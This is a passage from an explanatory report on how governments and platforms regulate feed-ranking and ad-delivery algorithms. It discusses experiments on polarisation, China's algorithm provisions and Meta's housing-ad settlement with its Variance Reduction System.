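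The Prosocial Ranking Challenge lasted much longer but found a smaller effect. Its index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The result only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, and it was one of ten main outcomes. If none of the rankings had any effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one result this strong about 40% of the time. But the estimates for all five rankings pointed in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had already found a reduction using a similar method, so the effect is probably real. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news.

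Changes in feeds may shift opinions on particular issues more easily than feelings about parties. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several subjects. For instance, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. Users who switched in the opposite direction showed no comparable change.

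One explanation is that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it changes which accounts people follow. People who tried it began following more conservative activists, whose posts would have kept appearing in a chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. This could also help explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes, since their participants had used the algorithm for years before it was turned off.

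If Gauthier and colleagues are right about this, a legal right to a chronological feed would do little for existing users, and the default setting for new users would matter more. But the evidence for this asymmetry is not conclusive. Only about a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, and because they had chosen it, they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how much they want to control what they see.

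An algorithm can also mislead people about one another. On Bluesky, users of the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. The feed did not change how they posted, liked or shared, at least within eight weeks.

### Wellbeing and compulsive use

Changes to ranking have rarely moved broad measures of wellbeing. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on life satisfaction in either direction, and Stray and colleagues found none on wellbeing in their longer trial. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that even large changes to ranking typically shift broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Narrower outcomes respond more. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, users reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others 2% less often, but their general wellbeing stayed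 the same. One platform at the workshop said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but could not make teenagers happier overall.

These averages can hide larger effects on a few people, as in the example of weight-loss videos. YouTube has tried to address this by reducing the amount of "unhealthy" content seen by the most exposed 5% of users, rather than by the average user.

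Studying compulsive use needs a different sort of experiment, such as paying people to stop. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news but were less polarised, and their wellbeing improved slightly. They used Facebook less after the payments ended, which suggests that some of their earlier use had been habit.

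Another approach is to let people limit their own use. Someone with perfect self-control would gain nothing from a limit on their future screen time, so wanting one is a sign of a self-control problem. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song offered people such limits and found that the limits substantially reduced use. They also paid people to cut down temporarily, and use stayed lower after the payments stopped. They estimated from these responses and an economic model of habit that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

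That estimate depends on the model, but the experiments are good evidence that many people use social media more than they would like. They don't show how much of the excess comes from the ranking objective. Deactivating Facebook removes notifications, messages and everything else on the site along with the feed, and a time limit doesn't change how the app ranks posts. Switching to a chronological feed changes only the ranking, and it reduced time on Facebook by a fifth, but people may have cut time they valued as well as time they regretted. To separate the two, a trial would have to change the ranking objective alone and ask people before and after how much they wanted to use the app.

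### Effects on creators and society

Nearly all of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with many millions of users. A politician who has learned that outrage spreads gains little by softening their tone for so small an audience. If the whole platform ranked constructive posts higher, the politician might gain by writing them.

Milli and colleagues point out that Twitter's chronological feed, which they compared with the engagement-ranked feed, was also affected by the engagement algorithm. It contained tweets by people who had spent years adapting to the algorithm, from accounts that users had often discovered through it. The difference between the two feeds may therefore understate the algorithm's effect on Twitter as a whole.

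Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarisation more if a platform adopts them for everyone. Creators would have new incentives, and less polarised people tend to share less polarising posts, which would improve their friends' feeds. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, and some creators might learn to write posts that sound compassionate but are as divisive as before.

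Six months was probably enough to capture the change in individuals, since Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. But running the same experiment for longer wouldn't show how politicians and newspapers would respond, because they have no reason to change while almost all of their readers still have the old feed. Testing their response would mean changing the ranking for an entire country or language community and comparing it with another. A company or a government could arrange that, but an outside researcher with a browser extension could not.

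## Who should choose the values, and how could governments and platforms agree on them?

An experiment can show that a new ranking cuts both the time people spend on an app and the news they see, but not how much news is worth giving up for a given cut in time. Someone has to decide that. The candidates are legislatures, regulators, companies negotiating with regulators, users, and panels of citizens, and in China the state decides.

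### Less compulsive use or more news

Suppose a platform can offer one of three feeds. The numbers are invented and describe an average user's week.

| Feed | Hours the user later regrets | News reports seen |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 40 |
| B | 1.5 | 25 |
| C | 1.0 | 10 |

Moving from A to B means 15 fewer news reports and 1.5 fewer regretted hours, or 10 reports given up for each hour saved. Moving from B to C means another 15 fewer reports but saves only half an hour, or 30 reports per hour. The best feed therefore depends on an exchange rate, k, the number of news reports worth giving up to save one regretted hour. A is best if k is below 10, B if it is between 10 and 30, and C if it is above 30.

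People will disagree about k. Suppose 60% of users put it at 5 and 40% put it at 50. A majority vote would choose A. The average rate is 23 (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 50), which would select B. If each user picks a feed, 60% get A and 40% get C.

Social choice theory is the study of such procedures for combining preferences. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, recommend it as a link between ethics and algorithms, but warn that there is "no entirely bottom-up or value-neutral method of ethics". Before anyone votes, someone has to decide what the options are, whose preferences count and which rights a vote can't override. Even the table above reflects a choice of this kind, since it counts news reports whether or not they are true.

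### A list of values

Jonathan Stray, who later led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, wrote the 2022 paper with 20 co-authors from universities, civil-society groups and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify. They merged four existing lists of values and risks, including one from a large BBC study of its users, and added ideas from feminist ethics and African philosophy. About 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and campaigners, then rated the values for particular kinds of recommender and discussed them at a workshop.

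The resulting table lists an interpretation of each value, a possible measurement and a design that might promote it. To measure control, for example, a platform could ask users whether they agree with the statement "I feel in control of my news feed", and to promote it, the platform could offer them better settings. The table is useful to a regulator that has already chosen a value and needs a way to measure it.

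The table doesn't rank the values, and many of them conflict. Respecting privacy may mean that a platform shouldn't guess whether someone is ill, even though an early warning might help them. Stray, Halevy and colleagues also ask whether a platform should refuse to show dieting videos to a user who asks for them, if it can tell that the user has an eating disorder. They give no answer, and list the lack of an agreed process for settling such conflicts as an open problem.

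Statistical methods can hide the choice of values, but someone still has to make it. In 2020, Milli and other researchers worked out the relative value of actions on Twitter by treating the rarely used "see less often" button as the true sign that a user disliked a tweet. They calculated the value of a like or a share from the data, but they had chosen the button as the standard, and a different standard could have produced different weights.

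### Legislatures and regulators

A legislature could settle the example by capping regretted time at two hours a week. That would rule out A, and a platform that wanted to show as much news as possible would then choose B. The best argument for letting legislators decide is that voters can remove those who choose badly. But laws are slow to change, and a majority with power over how much news people see, or which news, may use that power to help itself. Constitutions limit this power, especially in the United States.

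Legislators also struggle to decide how detailed a rule should be. Stray, Halevy and colleagues point out that a rule has to be precise enough to apply and general enough to cover very different recommenders, and that even a good metric doesn't settle what level is acceptable. The Illinois bill avoids the problem by leaving much of the decision to each company.

A regulator can study platforms' data and revise its guidance as the evidence changes. It can also set priorities for particular groups, as the European Commission did in its guidelines on minors. In the example, guidance might set a higher k for children than for adults, which gives their regretted hours more weight. But guidance often doesn't bind companies, and nobody elected the officials who write it. A regulator that takes instructions from ministers could also favour news outlets that ministers like.

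### Negotiated codes

A code of conduct lets companies and regulators work out the details together. Under Article 45 of the DSA, when a serious risk affects several large platforms, the European Commission can invite them to draw one up with national authorities, civil-society groups and others. The code should set specific objectives and indicators of progress, and the companies that sign it are expected to report their results.

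Signing a code gives a company a say in how regulators measure its performance. It also helps the company show that it is reducing risks, because the DSA lists cooperation through codes among the measures a platform can take. Under the law's recitals, which explain its articles, taking part in a code does not by itself create a presumption of compliance, but the Commission may consider an unexplained refusal to take part when deciding whether a platform has broken the law.

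The penalty for breaking a code is weak. Independent auditors check whether the largest platforms keep their commitments, but if companies systematically fail, the Commission and the board of national regulators may only "invite" them to take action. Companies can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, but only for breaching the DSA itself. They can also leave a code, as Twitter did in 2023 when it withdrew from the EU's code on disinformation, although its legal duties under the DSA remained.

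In the news example, a code could set a ceiling for regretted hours and a floor for news reports. In the negotiation, the platforms would have the best data, and a commercial reason to prefer feed A if it earned the most advertising revenue. Publishers would probably want A too, because it shows the most news. People who can't stop scrolling would depend on a civil-society group to speak for them. The parties might well settle on B because each could accept it, but their choice would reflect their bargaining power as much as the right value of k.

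### Users and citizens' panels

Letting users state their own preferences avoids imposing one trade-off between values on everybody, but it is hard to know when to believe what they say. Stray, Halevy and colleagues note that people may be uninformed, coerced or addicted, or may have learned to expect little. Some will also misstate their preferences to get a better result, as when creators insist that their posts are relevant to everyone.

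A well-informed voter benefits people who never use the app, but a user deciding how much news to see has no particular reason to count that benefit. Most users never change their settings anyway, so whoever picks the default decides for them.

A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group, like a jury, that hears evidence and discusses a question with the help of facilitators. Ireland has held one on abortion law, and France has held one on climate policy. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, suggest combining assemblies with software that collects views from much larger groups. Taiwan has used one such program, Polis, in consultations on digital policy. Participants submit comments and vote on other people's. Polis then groups participants by how they voted and shows how much support each comment has in each group.

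A panel could compare feeds A, B and C after hearing from journalists and from people who struggle to put their phones down. Its members would be better informed than survey respondents and less exposed to lobbying than the people drafting a code. But a panel has no authority unless a government or company agrees to follow it, and whoever selects the options can steer the result. A platform with users in a hundred countries would also have to decide whose citizens to ask. A legislature could partly make up for a panel's lack of authority by commissioning one before it sets a cap. Elected politicians would still make the final decision, but they would have to explain any departure from the panel's advice.

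### A right to constructive optimisation

Naudts, Helberger and colleagues, scholars linked to the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, would start from what people are owed as citizens. Their paper *A Right to Constructive Optimization* (2025) argues that the largest platforms perform a public function, so people can legitimately demand that these platforms respect their interests when optimising. It takes two values from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Self-development means being able to learn, use one's abilities and express one's experience. Self-determination means having a say in what one does and the conditions one lives under. In their view, platforms should promote both on terms that are inclusive, politically equal, reasonable and public.

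Both values can apply to both sides of the news example. Someone who can't stop scrolling has lost some self-determination, but so has a citizen who doesn't know what the government is doing. The proposed right therefore wouldn't supply a value for k. It would be more useful against a company that privately chose feed A because that feed earned the most, then described the result as personalisation. Naudts and colleagues propose using the right as a standard to judge the DSA and to interpret existing legal initiatives.

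An earlier study from the same institute, *Toward Constructive Optimisation* (2024), proposes regulating the whole "stack" behind a recommender: the goals set by managers, the performance indicators used by business departments, staff reviews, hiring, data collection and the design of the app. This would cover incentives that a rule about the ranking formula alone would miss. It would also involve regulators deeply in how a business is run, and the study concedes that such a broad view can be "overwhelming".

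### Bridging-based ranking

A government might prefer a ranking rule that doesn't require officials to judge individual posts. Bridging-based ranking is the best-known candidate. It aims to increase understanding and trust between people on different sides of a divide, usually by rewarding content that wins approval from people who normally disagree. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes one way to do this, which starts from the share of each group that agrees with a statement.

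Community Notes, a feature on X that lets users add context to misleading posts, uses a method that doesn't need fixed groups. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the feature's original title, describes an algorithm that places raters and notes along a spectrum of opinion. A simplified version is:

predicted rating = h + n × r

Here r is the rater's position on the spectrum and n is the note's. If the rater and the note are on the same side, n × r is positive and the system predicts a higher rating. The remaining term, h, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for which side it is on, and X uses it to decide which notes to show.

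Suppose 900 raters are at −1 and 100 are at +1. The first group gives one note the top rating of 1 and the second group gives it 0, so its average rating is 0.9. Solving h − n = 1 and h + n = 0 gives h = 0.5 and n = −0.5. Everyone gives a second note 0.8, so its h is 0.8 and its n is 0. Ranking by h therefore puts the second note above the first, even though the first has the higher average. The real algorithm also estimates the raters' positions from their ratings and allows for raters who rate every note highly.

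Companies have used the idea elsewhere. According to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), Meta began rewarding comments with "diverse engagement" in 2021, after finding in internal experiments that this reduced polarising content and views of bullying comments. YouTube uses a bridging algorithm to select notes on videos. Jigsaw, a Google unit, instead scores text for qualities such as curiosity and nuance, which requires no information about users.

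*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues for using bridging to select replies to misinformation. It describes the method as neutral between viewpoints and usable on a large scale "without overt platform or government discretion". That would be an advantage over a list of credible sources, which somebody has to compile.

Someone must still decide which divides matter. A system that rewards agreement between left and right may promote a prejudice that both sides hold against a minority. Ovadya and Thorburn, who support bridging, raise this objection. They also warn that fake accounts could manipulate the scores, and that the method may mostly promote cat videos, which people of all parties enjoy. An accurate report that embarrasses one party could do badly because it may not appeal to both sides.

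Other critics dispute the goal, arguing that certain groups are so hostile to human rights that nobody should build bridges to them, or that fierce conflict is sometimes necessary for social change. Success is also difficult to measure. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention reduced hostility between parties but increased support for partisan violence. No algorithm can determine whether that counts as an improvement, and the two writers would ideally leave such decisions to the people affected.

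Competition may also discourage companies from adopting bridging if it reduces engagement in the short term. A rule that applied to every large platform would ease that problem. But the rule wouldn't settle how much time people should spend on the app, so someone would still have to choose between feeds A, B and C.

### China's algorithm provisions

In 2019, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, told online services to build recommender systems that "promote mainstream values". The South China Morning Post's *China's internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote 'mainstream values'* described this as a new strategy to extend the reach of government propaganda. A much fuller set of rules took effect in March 2022. Friedmann (2026), in *Great Disappearance Acts*, calls it "arguably the most far-reaching attempt to regulate aspects of recommendation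 algorithms".

The main requirements are as follows, according to a translation by a Stanford University project, DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Values (Articles 6 and 11) | Uphold "mainstream value orientations", spread "positive energy", and display suitable content on front pages, trending lists and pop-ups |
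| Compulsive use (Articles 8 and 18) | Don't use models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and don't lead minors into online addiction |
| Users' choice (Articles 16 and 17) | Explain how the algorithm works, offer an option without personal targeting or an off switch, and let users choose or delete the tags used to profile them |
| Registry (Articles 24 to 26) | Register any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and display the registration number |
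| Inspection (Articles 27 and 28) | Carry out security assessments, keep network records, and give inspectors technical help and data |

The provisions don't define mainstream values, although the first article mentions "Socialist core" values. They also don't define addiction or set a limit on time spent. The CAC and the three other agencies that issued the provisions therefore have a lot of room to interpret them.

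A company must register a service within ten working days of launching it. It must describe the type of algorithm and where it is used, and submit a self-assessment, but ranking weights are not among the listed items. The registry therefore gives the CAC a more reliable record of who operates an algorithm than of what it optimises. In August 2025, Beijing's regulator went further and directed platforms to publish the rationale, objectives and operation of their algorithms, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025).

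Fines for breaking the rules on addiction, opting out or registration range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, unless another law sets a different penalty. The maximum, about $14,000, is trivial for a company the size of ByteDance, which owns Douyin. Authorities can also suspend updates to a service, which is a much more serious threat to an app that depends on new videos. They handle breaches of the articles on mainstream values under other rules.

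### The campaign against narrow feeds

In November 2024, the CAC and its partner agencies began a campaign against "information cocoons", feeds that keep showing people more of what they already like. The campaign also covered compulsive use, rigged trending lists, unfair pricing and the treatment of delivery riders. Companies had until the end of December to inspect themselves. Officials checked the results in January and were due to finish a deeper assessment by 14 February, according to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues* (2024).

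China Daily reports that the campaign banned platforms from promoting highly similar content and required them to offer a "not interested" option and disclose how their trending lists worked. Cai Ming, a lawyer at the Guantao firm, writes in *Algorithm Compliance from the Perspective of the "Clear and Bright" Campaign* that the inspectors' checklist covered how users select interests, how platforms manage profile tags and whether measures against addiction worked.

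Companies responded quickly. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, introduced a tool that lets users see what they have been watching and adjust it, and the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu added an "Explore More" button (Dou, 2025, *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms*). The video app Kuaishou promised to direct traffic worth 100 billion yuan ($13.6 billion) to trustworthy and high-quality material in 2025, Sixth Tone reports. At a CAC event that March, platforms signed a joint declaration on using algorithms for good.

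The CAC has since extended this approach to shopping, travel and delivery apps. TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026) reports that 14 platforms had introduced 63 measures and made 139 commitments by May 2026. The commitments resemble the pledges in a European code, but a Chinese company would find it much harder to withdraw from them.

There is little evidence that the campaign has broadened what people see. When the CAC announced its results in May 2025, an official conceded that some features were ineffective and that recommended content was often low-quality. In September 2026, Wang and Zhang, two researchers at the China Research Institute for Science Popularization, wrote in *How Can "Cocoon-Breaking" Features Really Break Information Cocoons?* that platforms had buried the new controls deep in their menus and that hardly anyone used them. When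 people did, the feed soon narrowed again unless they responded strongly to the new material.

Sources disagree about whether platforms benefit commercially from showing users similar content. Caixin Global's *The growing challenges of internet platforms spur calls for reform and balance* (2025) suggests that their business models may favour it. Douyin's president, Han Shangyou, told the March 2025 event that users quickly tire of a single kind of video, and that Douyin therefore pursues more than 100 objectives at once. If Han is right, some variety is good for business, and it would be hard to tell how much of any change the campaign caused.

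It is also uncertain whether more variety would help. Ovadya and Thorburn cite research suggesting that indiscriminately showing people posts from the other side can worsen relations between groups. Without a published comparison between users who got the new feeds and similar users who didn't, nobody outside the companies can say whether the campaign reduced compulsive use or changed anyone's views.

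The effect on official content is easier to see. In 2024 Weibo, a service similar to X, began working with media outlets to get more "positive energy" topics onto its trending list. According to *What Kind of Internet Algorithms Do We Need Today?* (Li, Lei and Zhou, 2025), Weibo's chief executive, Wang Gaofei, said at an event run by the regulator that media outlets were the source of 96% of that year's trending current-affairs topics. Outlets can tag their posts with labels such as "official response" or "thematic propaganda", and Weibo uses these labels to give original content extra weight. Wang gave no comparable percentage for earlier years, so the figure doesn't show how much the partnership changed.

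### Protection or censorship?

The Chinese government presents its rules as protection for the public. In *Better Serving the Country and Benefiting the People through Governance of the Online Ecosystem*, Zhuang Rongwen (2026), who heads the CAC, cites fraud, online abuse and harm to children, and admits that algorithms still create information cocoons and induce addiction. Many of the same concerns motivate European and American proposals. China also gives users the right to turn off personalised recommendations, which most governments don't guarantee.

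There is some public support for platforms taking an active role. In a survey of 2,823 Chinese people aged 18 to 35, 70.9% said they expected platforms to promote healthy views on marriage and relationships. Beijing Normal University ran the survey with social media companies, and the university's Fang Zengquan discusses it in a People's Daily article, *Don't Let Algorithms "Lock In" Young People's Views on Marriage and Childbearing* (2026).

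The objection is that the state is also protecting itself. Zhuang is a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department, and his article quotes President Xi Jinping's warning that a party unable to master the internet can't stay in power for long. It reports that the CAC's campaigns removed 828 million items and acted against 170 million accounts between 2021 and 2025. Those totals include fraud and abuse as well as political speech, but the CAC decides what counts as each.

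China's algorithm provisions let the state influence what platforms show in ways that companies may not. Article 14 forbids platforms to manipulate trending lists to influence public opinion, while Article 11 requires them to intervene manually to display content that fits mainstream values. In September 2025, the CAC had the news app Toutiao warned and the responsible staff punished because inappropriate content had appeared on its main trending list, according to gmt8press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully investigated and dealt with the case* (2025).

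A push for more varied recommendations can also become a way to promote approved opinions. Fang complains that algorithms trap young people in a single, often fearful, view of marriage. He proposes giving extra traffic to creators who promote equal and less materialistic relationships, and removing videos that stir up hostility between the sexes or exaggerate family conflict. Some of those videos may be clickbait, but others may be honest accounts of bad marriages, and removing them would narrow the range of opinion viewers see.

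Another country could adopt China's rules on addiction and opting out without the articles on mainstream values. Within China, these rules operate alongside Article 13, which bars platforms from distributing news from outlets the state hasn't approved. A Chinese platform could therefore cut its users' regretted time from three hours to one and still show them 40 news reports a week, all from approved outlets.

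## How can a ban on discrimination become a numerical target?

The US Fair Housing Act bans discrimination in housing, including in housing adverts, based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. Congress has already chosen the value to protect, but the Act sets no numerical limit on how far the audience that sees an advert may differ from the audience that could have seen it. In 2022 the US Justice Department and Meta settled a lawsuit by agreeing to set one. The settlement is the clearest example so far of a government negotiating a limit on the measured results of a live ranking system.

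### How an advert open to everyone gets a skewed audience

Early concern about online adverts centred on targeting, where advertisers choose which groups of people to include or exclude. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) showed that Facebook's own delivery system could also skew an audience by demographic group, even when the advertiser had targeted very broadly. The study traced the skew to Facebook's predictions of how relevant an advert was to different groups, and to the market for their attention. An advert's content and budget both affected the skew.

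These effects arise in an auction. When a user reaches an advertising slot, Meta's system compares the adverts that could fill it and shows the one with the highest total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes the estimated action rate as the predicted probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad.

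Suppose a landlord advertising a flat bids $2 per click, and the advert has a quality score of 0.01. The system predicts a 3% chance that a certain woman will click and a 2% chance that a certain man will. The advert is worth 0.07 in her auction (2 × 0.03 + 0.01) and 0.05 in his. If the best rival advert is worth 0.06 in both auctions, the difference of one percentage point in predicted clicks means that only the woman sees the landlord's advert.

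Prices can skew delivery even when the predictions are equal. With a prediction of 2.5% for both users, the landlord's advert is worth 0.06 in each auction. If rival adverts are worth 0.08 in the woman's auction and 0.05 in the man's, only the man sees the landlord's. If the landlord could afford to bid $3, the advert would be worth 0.085 and reach both users, so a small budget can narrow an audience.

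### Removing the sensitive data first

Meta's first remedy was to restrict the inputs. Under a 2019 settlement with civil-rights groups, it limited the targeting options for housing, job and credit adverts. It also replaced a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, did not use age, gender or postcode.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an outside audit that found the bias had persisted. Online behaviour presumably revealed much of what Meta had removed.

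The U.S. Department of Justice sued Meta in June 2022, following a complaint the housing department opened in 2018. It alleged both disparate treatment, meaning that Meta intentionally classified users by protected characteristics, and disparate impact, meaning that Meta's practices harmed protected groups whatever the intention. This was the federal government's first case over algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

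Meta denied any wrongdoing and settled at once. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed. It also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing adverts and to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which changes who sees those adverts.

### Measuring the gap

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) compares two audiences for each housing advert. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has received at least one advert of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone in that group who has seen this advert. The settlement calls the difference between them a "variance", though it is not the statistical quantity of that name. In the compliance reports, the formula is:

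variance = ½ × (sum over all groups of |eligible share − delivered share|)

The shares are of impressions, each of which is one display of an advert to one user. The formula halves the sum because each extra impression for one group is one fewer for another, so the sum counts it twice.

If an advert's eligible audience is 50% women and its delivered audience is 65% women, the variance is ½ × (|0.50 − 0.65| + |0.50 − 0.35|) = 0.15, or 15%. This exceeds both of the settlement's limits, 10% and 5%. Out of 1,000 impressions, 650 would have gone to women and 350 to men.

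Meta can't take those impressions back, so it has to make up for them in later delivery. Suppose the advert will have 1,000 more impressions. To finish within the 10% limit, Meta can deliver at most 1,200 of the 2,000 impressions to women, so women can receive at most 550 of the next 1,000. To finish within 5%, they can receive at most 450. To close the gap completely, Meta would have to deliver 350 to women and 650 to men, the reverse of the first 1,000.

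The settlement calculates the eligible shares by weighting each person by how many adverts they saw in the past month. If women were half of the eligible users but had received 60% of all adverts shown to the group, the baseline would be 60% women, and an advert with that audience would have no variance. The weighting accounts for heavy users offering more chances to show an advert, but it also means that people who use Facebook less have less influence on the baseline.

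A numerical limit is easier to set for housing adverts than for ordinary posts in a feed. The advertiser chooses an audience, which can be compared with the audience the advert reaches, whereas an ordinary post has no declared audience to use as a baseline.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

The settlement limited the result and left the method to Meta. Meta's method changes bids in the auction:

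1. The advertiser labels the advert as housing, employment or credit. Meta also looks for unlabelled adverts of these kinds and refuses to run them without the label.
2. The advert competes in auctions until enough people have seen it for the system to measure its audience.
3. The VRS compares that audience with the eligible one, by sex and by estimated race.
4. When the advert next competes for a slot, a machine-learning model predicts whether a higher or lower bid for that viewer would narrow the gap. The VRS then multiplies the bid accordingly.
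5. The system repeats the measurement and the adjustments for as long as the advert runs.

In the landlord's first auction, a multiplier of 1.5 would raise the bid for the man from $2 to $3 and the advert's total value from 0.05 to 0.07, which would beat the rival's 0.06. A multiplier of 0.8 would cut the value for the woman from 0.07 to 0.058, and the advert would lose.

Imana and colleagues explain that the model receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of the gap, but not the viewer's sex or race. The summary presumably contains some information related to sex and race, or the adjustments couldn't move the audience in the right direction.

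Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but has no record of their race, so it estimates race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census data on surnames and places. Suppose half the people with a user's surname are Black and half are white, and the user's area is home to 0.04% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population. The ratio of 0.5 × 0.04 to 0.5 × 0.01 is four to one, so the estimated probability that the user is Black is 80%.

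The system then counts impressions in four groups: White, Hispanic, African American and Other. To protect privacy, it works with totals and adds random noise to them.

Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checks Meta's figures, ran tests on artificial data. Its report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), found that both the gap and the share of adverts within the limits were sensitive to the estimated probability Meta requires before assigning someone to a group. Guidehouse accepted Meta's threshold of 50% as consistent with academic and regulatory practice. The race figures leave out users whose area Meta can't estimate or whose area has fewer than 100 adults.

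### Targets and results

The settlement left the two sides to agree on the targets by mid-December 2022 and required Meta to report on its tests at monthly meetings. If they failed to agree, the entire settlement would lapse and the government could go back to suing. They reached final agreement on the targets in January 2023, after a short extension.

The figures therefore came from a negotiation in which Meta knew what its new system could do. They were not derived from the Fair Housing Act, and an advert with a gap of 9% could still be discriminatory in a wider sense.

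Each target is a minimum for coverage, the parties' term for the percentage of adverts that fall within a limit. This table gives the targets for housing adverts with more than 1,000 impressions, which are the vast majority. The targets come from a letter to the court by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023). The last column gives the results that Guidehouse verified.

| Gap and limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 onwards | Result, May–August 2024 |
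|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

A second, slightly lower set of targets covers all housing adverts with at least 300 impressions. Meta met those too. Between May and August 2024, for instance, 83.8% of these adverts had a race gap of at most 10%, against a target of 80.1%.

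The advert with a 15% gap would not by itself have put Meta in breach. From December 2023, the targets allowed up to 8.3% of the larger adverts to exceed the 10% limit for sex, and up to 19% to exceed it for race. A landlord whose advert was one of these, or a tenant who never saw it, would have had no grounds for complaint under the targets.

### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays its fees. The Justice Department had to consent, and neither side could propose a firm that had already worked for it on the case. Every four months Meta submits a report, and Guidehouse either verifies it or explains why it can't. If the two disagree about what data Guidehouse needs, the dispute can go to the judge.

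For each advert, Meta gives Guidehouse the totals for each group in the eligible and delivered audiences. Guidehouse recalculates the gaps and coverage, and in the fifth report its figures matched Meta's exactly. Guidehouse also built an artificial dataset of 10 million users and 10,000 adverts to test how Meta samples audiences and estimates race.

Where incomplete data left doubt about an advert, Guidehouse counted it as outside the limits. This lowered coverage for race at the 10% limit from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target.

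Guidehouse checks Meta's calculations thoroughly but checks the data behind them only to a limited extent. Imana and colleagues point out that it has no privileged access to Meta's internal data and runs no test adverts, so it can't readily tell whether the totals are accurate. It also receives no information about costs.

If Meta misses a target once, it must explain why and say how it will meet the target next time. After two misses in a row, the parties can start a dispute procedure that may end in court. According to Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Guidehouse verified compliance in its first two reports. It did so again in its fifth. By November 2025 the court's docket showed no filings after January 2023, so neither side had asked the judge to intervene.

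### What outsiders found

Compliance reports show how many adverts met the limits with the VRS running, but not how many would have met them without it. To test the system's effect, Imana and colleagues ran identical adverts in pairs, one with the VRS and one without. Advertisers must label real housing adverts, which switches the VRS on, so the researchers used other adverts and labelled only one of each pair as housing. Some promoted hair products, which they expected to reach mainly Black women, or golf, which they expected to reach mainly white men. Others were for universities, insurance and financial services.

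They ran 36 pairs of adverts, half to study sex and half to study race. Each advert ran for one day on a $20 budget, with an audience drawn from North Carolina's voter records and balanced by race and sex. Without the VRS, the race gap exceeded 10% in all 18 race pairs. With it, the gap was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15.

The researchers had to estimate the eligible shares from the average delivery of the VRS adverts, so those adverts may look closer to the baseline than they were. The effect on race is still large. In one comparison, the Black share of the hair-product advert's audience fell from 60–65% to 43–44%.

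The effect on sex was much smaller, because 15 of the 18 adverts (83%) had a gap below 5% even without the VRS, just under the 84.5% that the settlement requires. The sample is small and contains no housing adverts, but it suggests that meeting the target for sex may have required little change.

Across all the pairs, the VRS also reduced adverts' average reach by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. Meta's system spends the landlord's budget on more expensive impressions, and the landlord can't see this. The campaigns were tiny and the VRS took several hours to begin working, so the cost to a large advertiser may be different.

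Some of the narrowing came from levelling down, which means making groups more equal by reducing what the better-served group receives. If the advert with 650 impressions to women and 350 to men lost 300 of the women's impressions, its gap would fall from 15% to zero, but no man would be better off. In four of six pairs for the hair-product advert, the VRS version reached fewer people in both groups. Imana and colleagues also tried another method, budget-splitting, which reached more people in every group than the VRS did and cost advertisers less. If that result holds more widely, a good part of the extra cost comes from Meta's design rather than from the limit.

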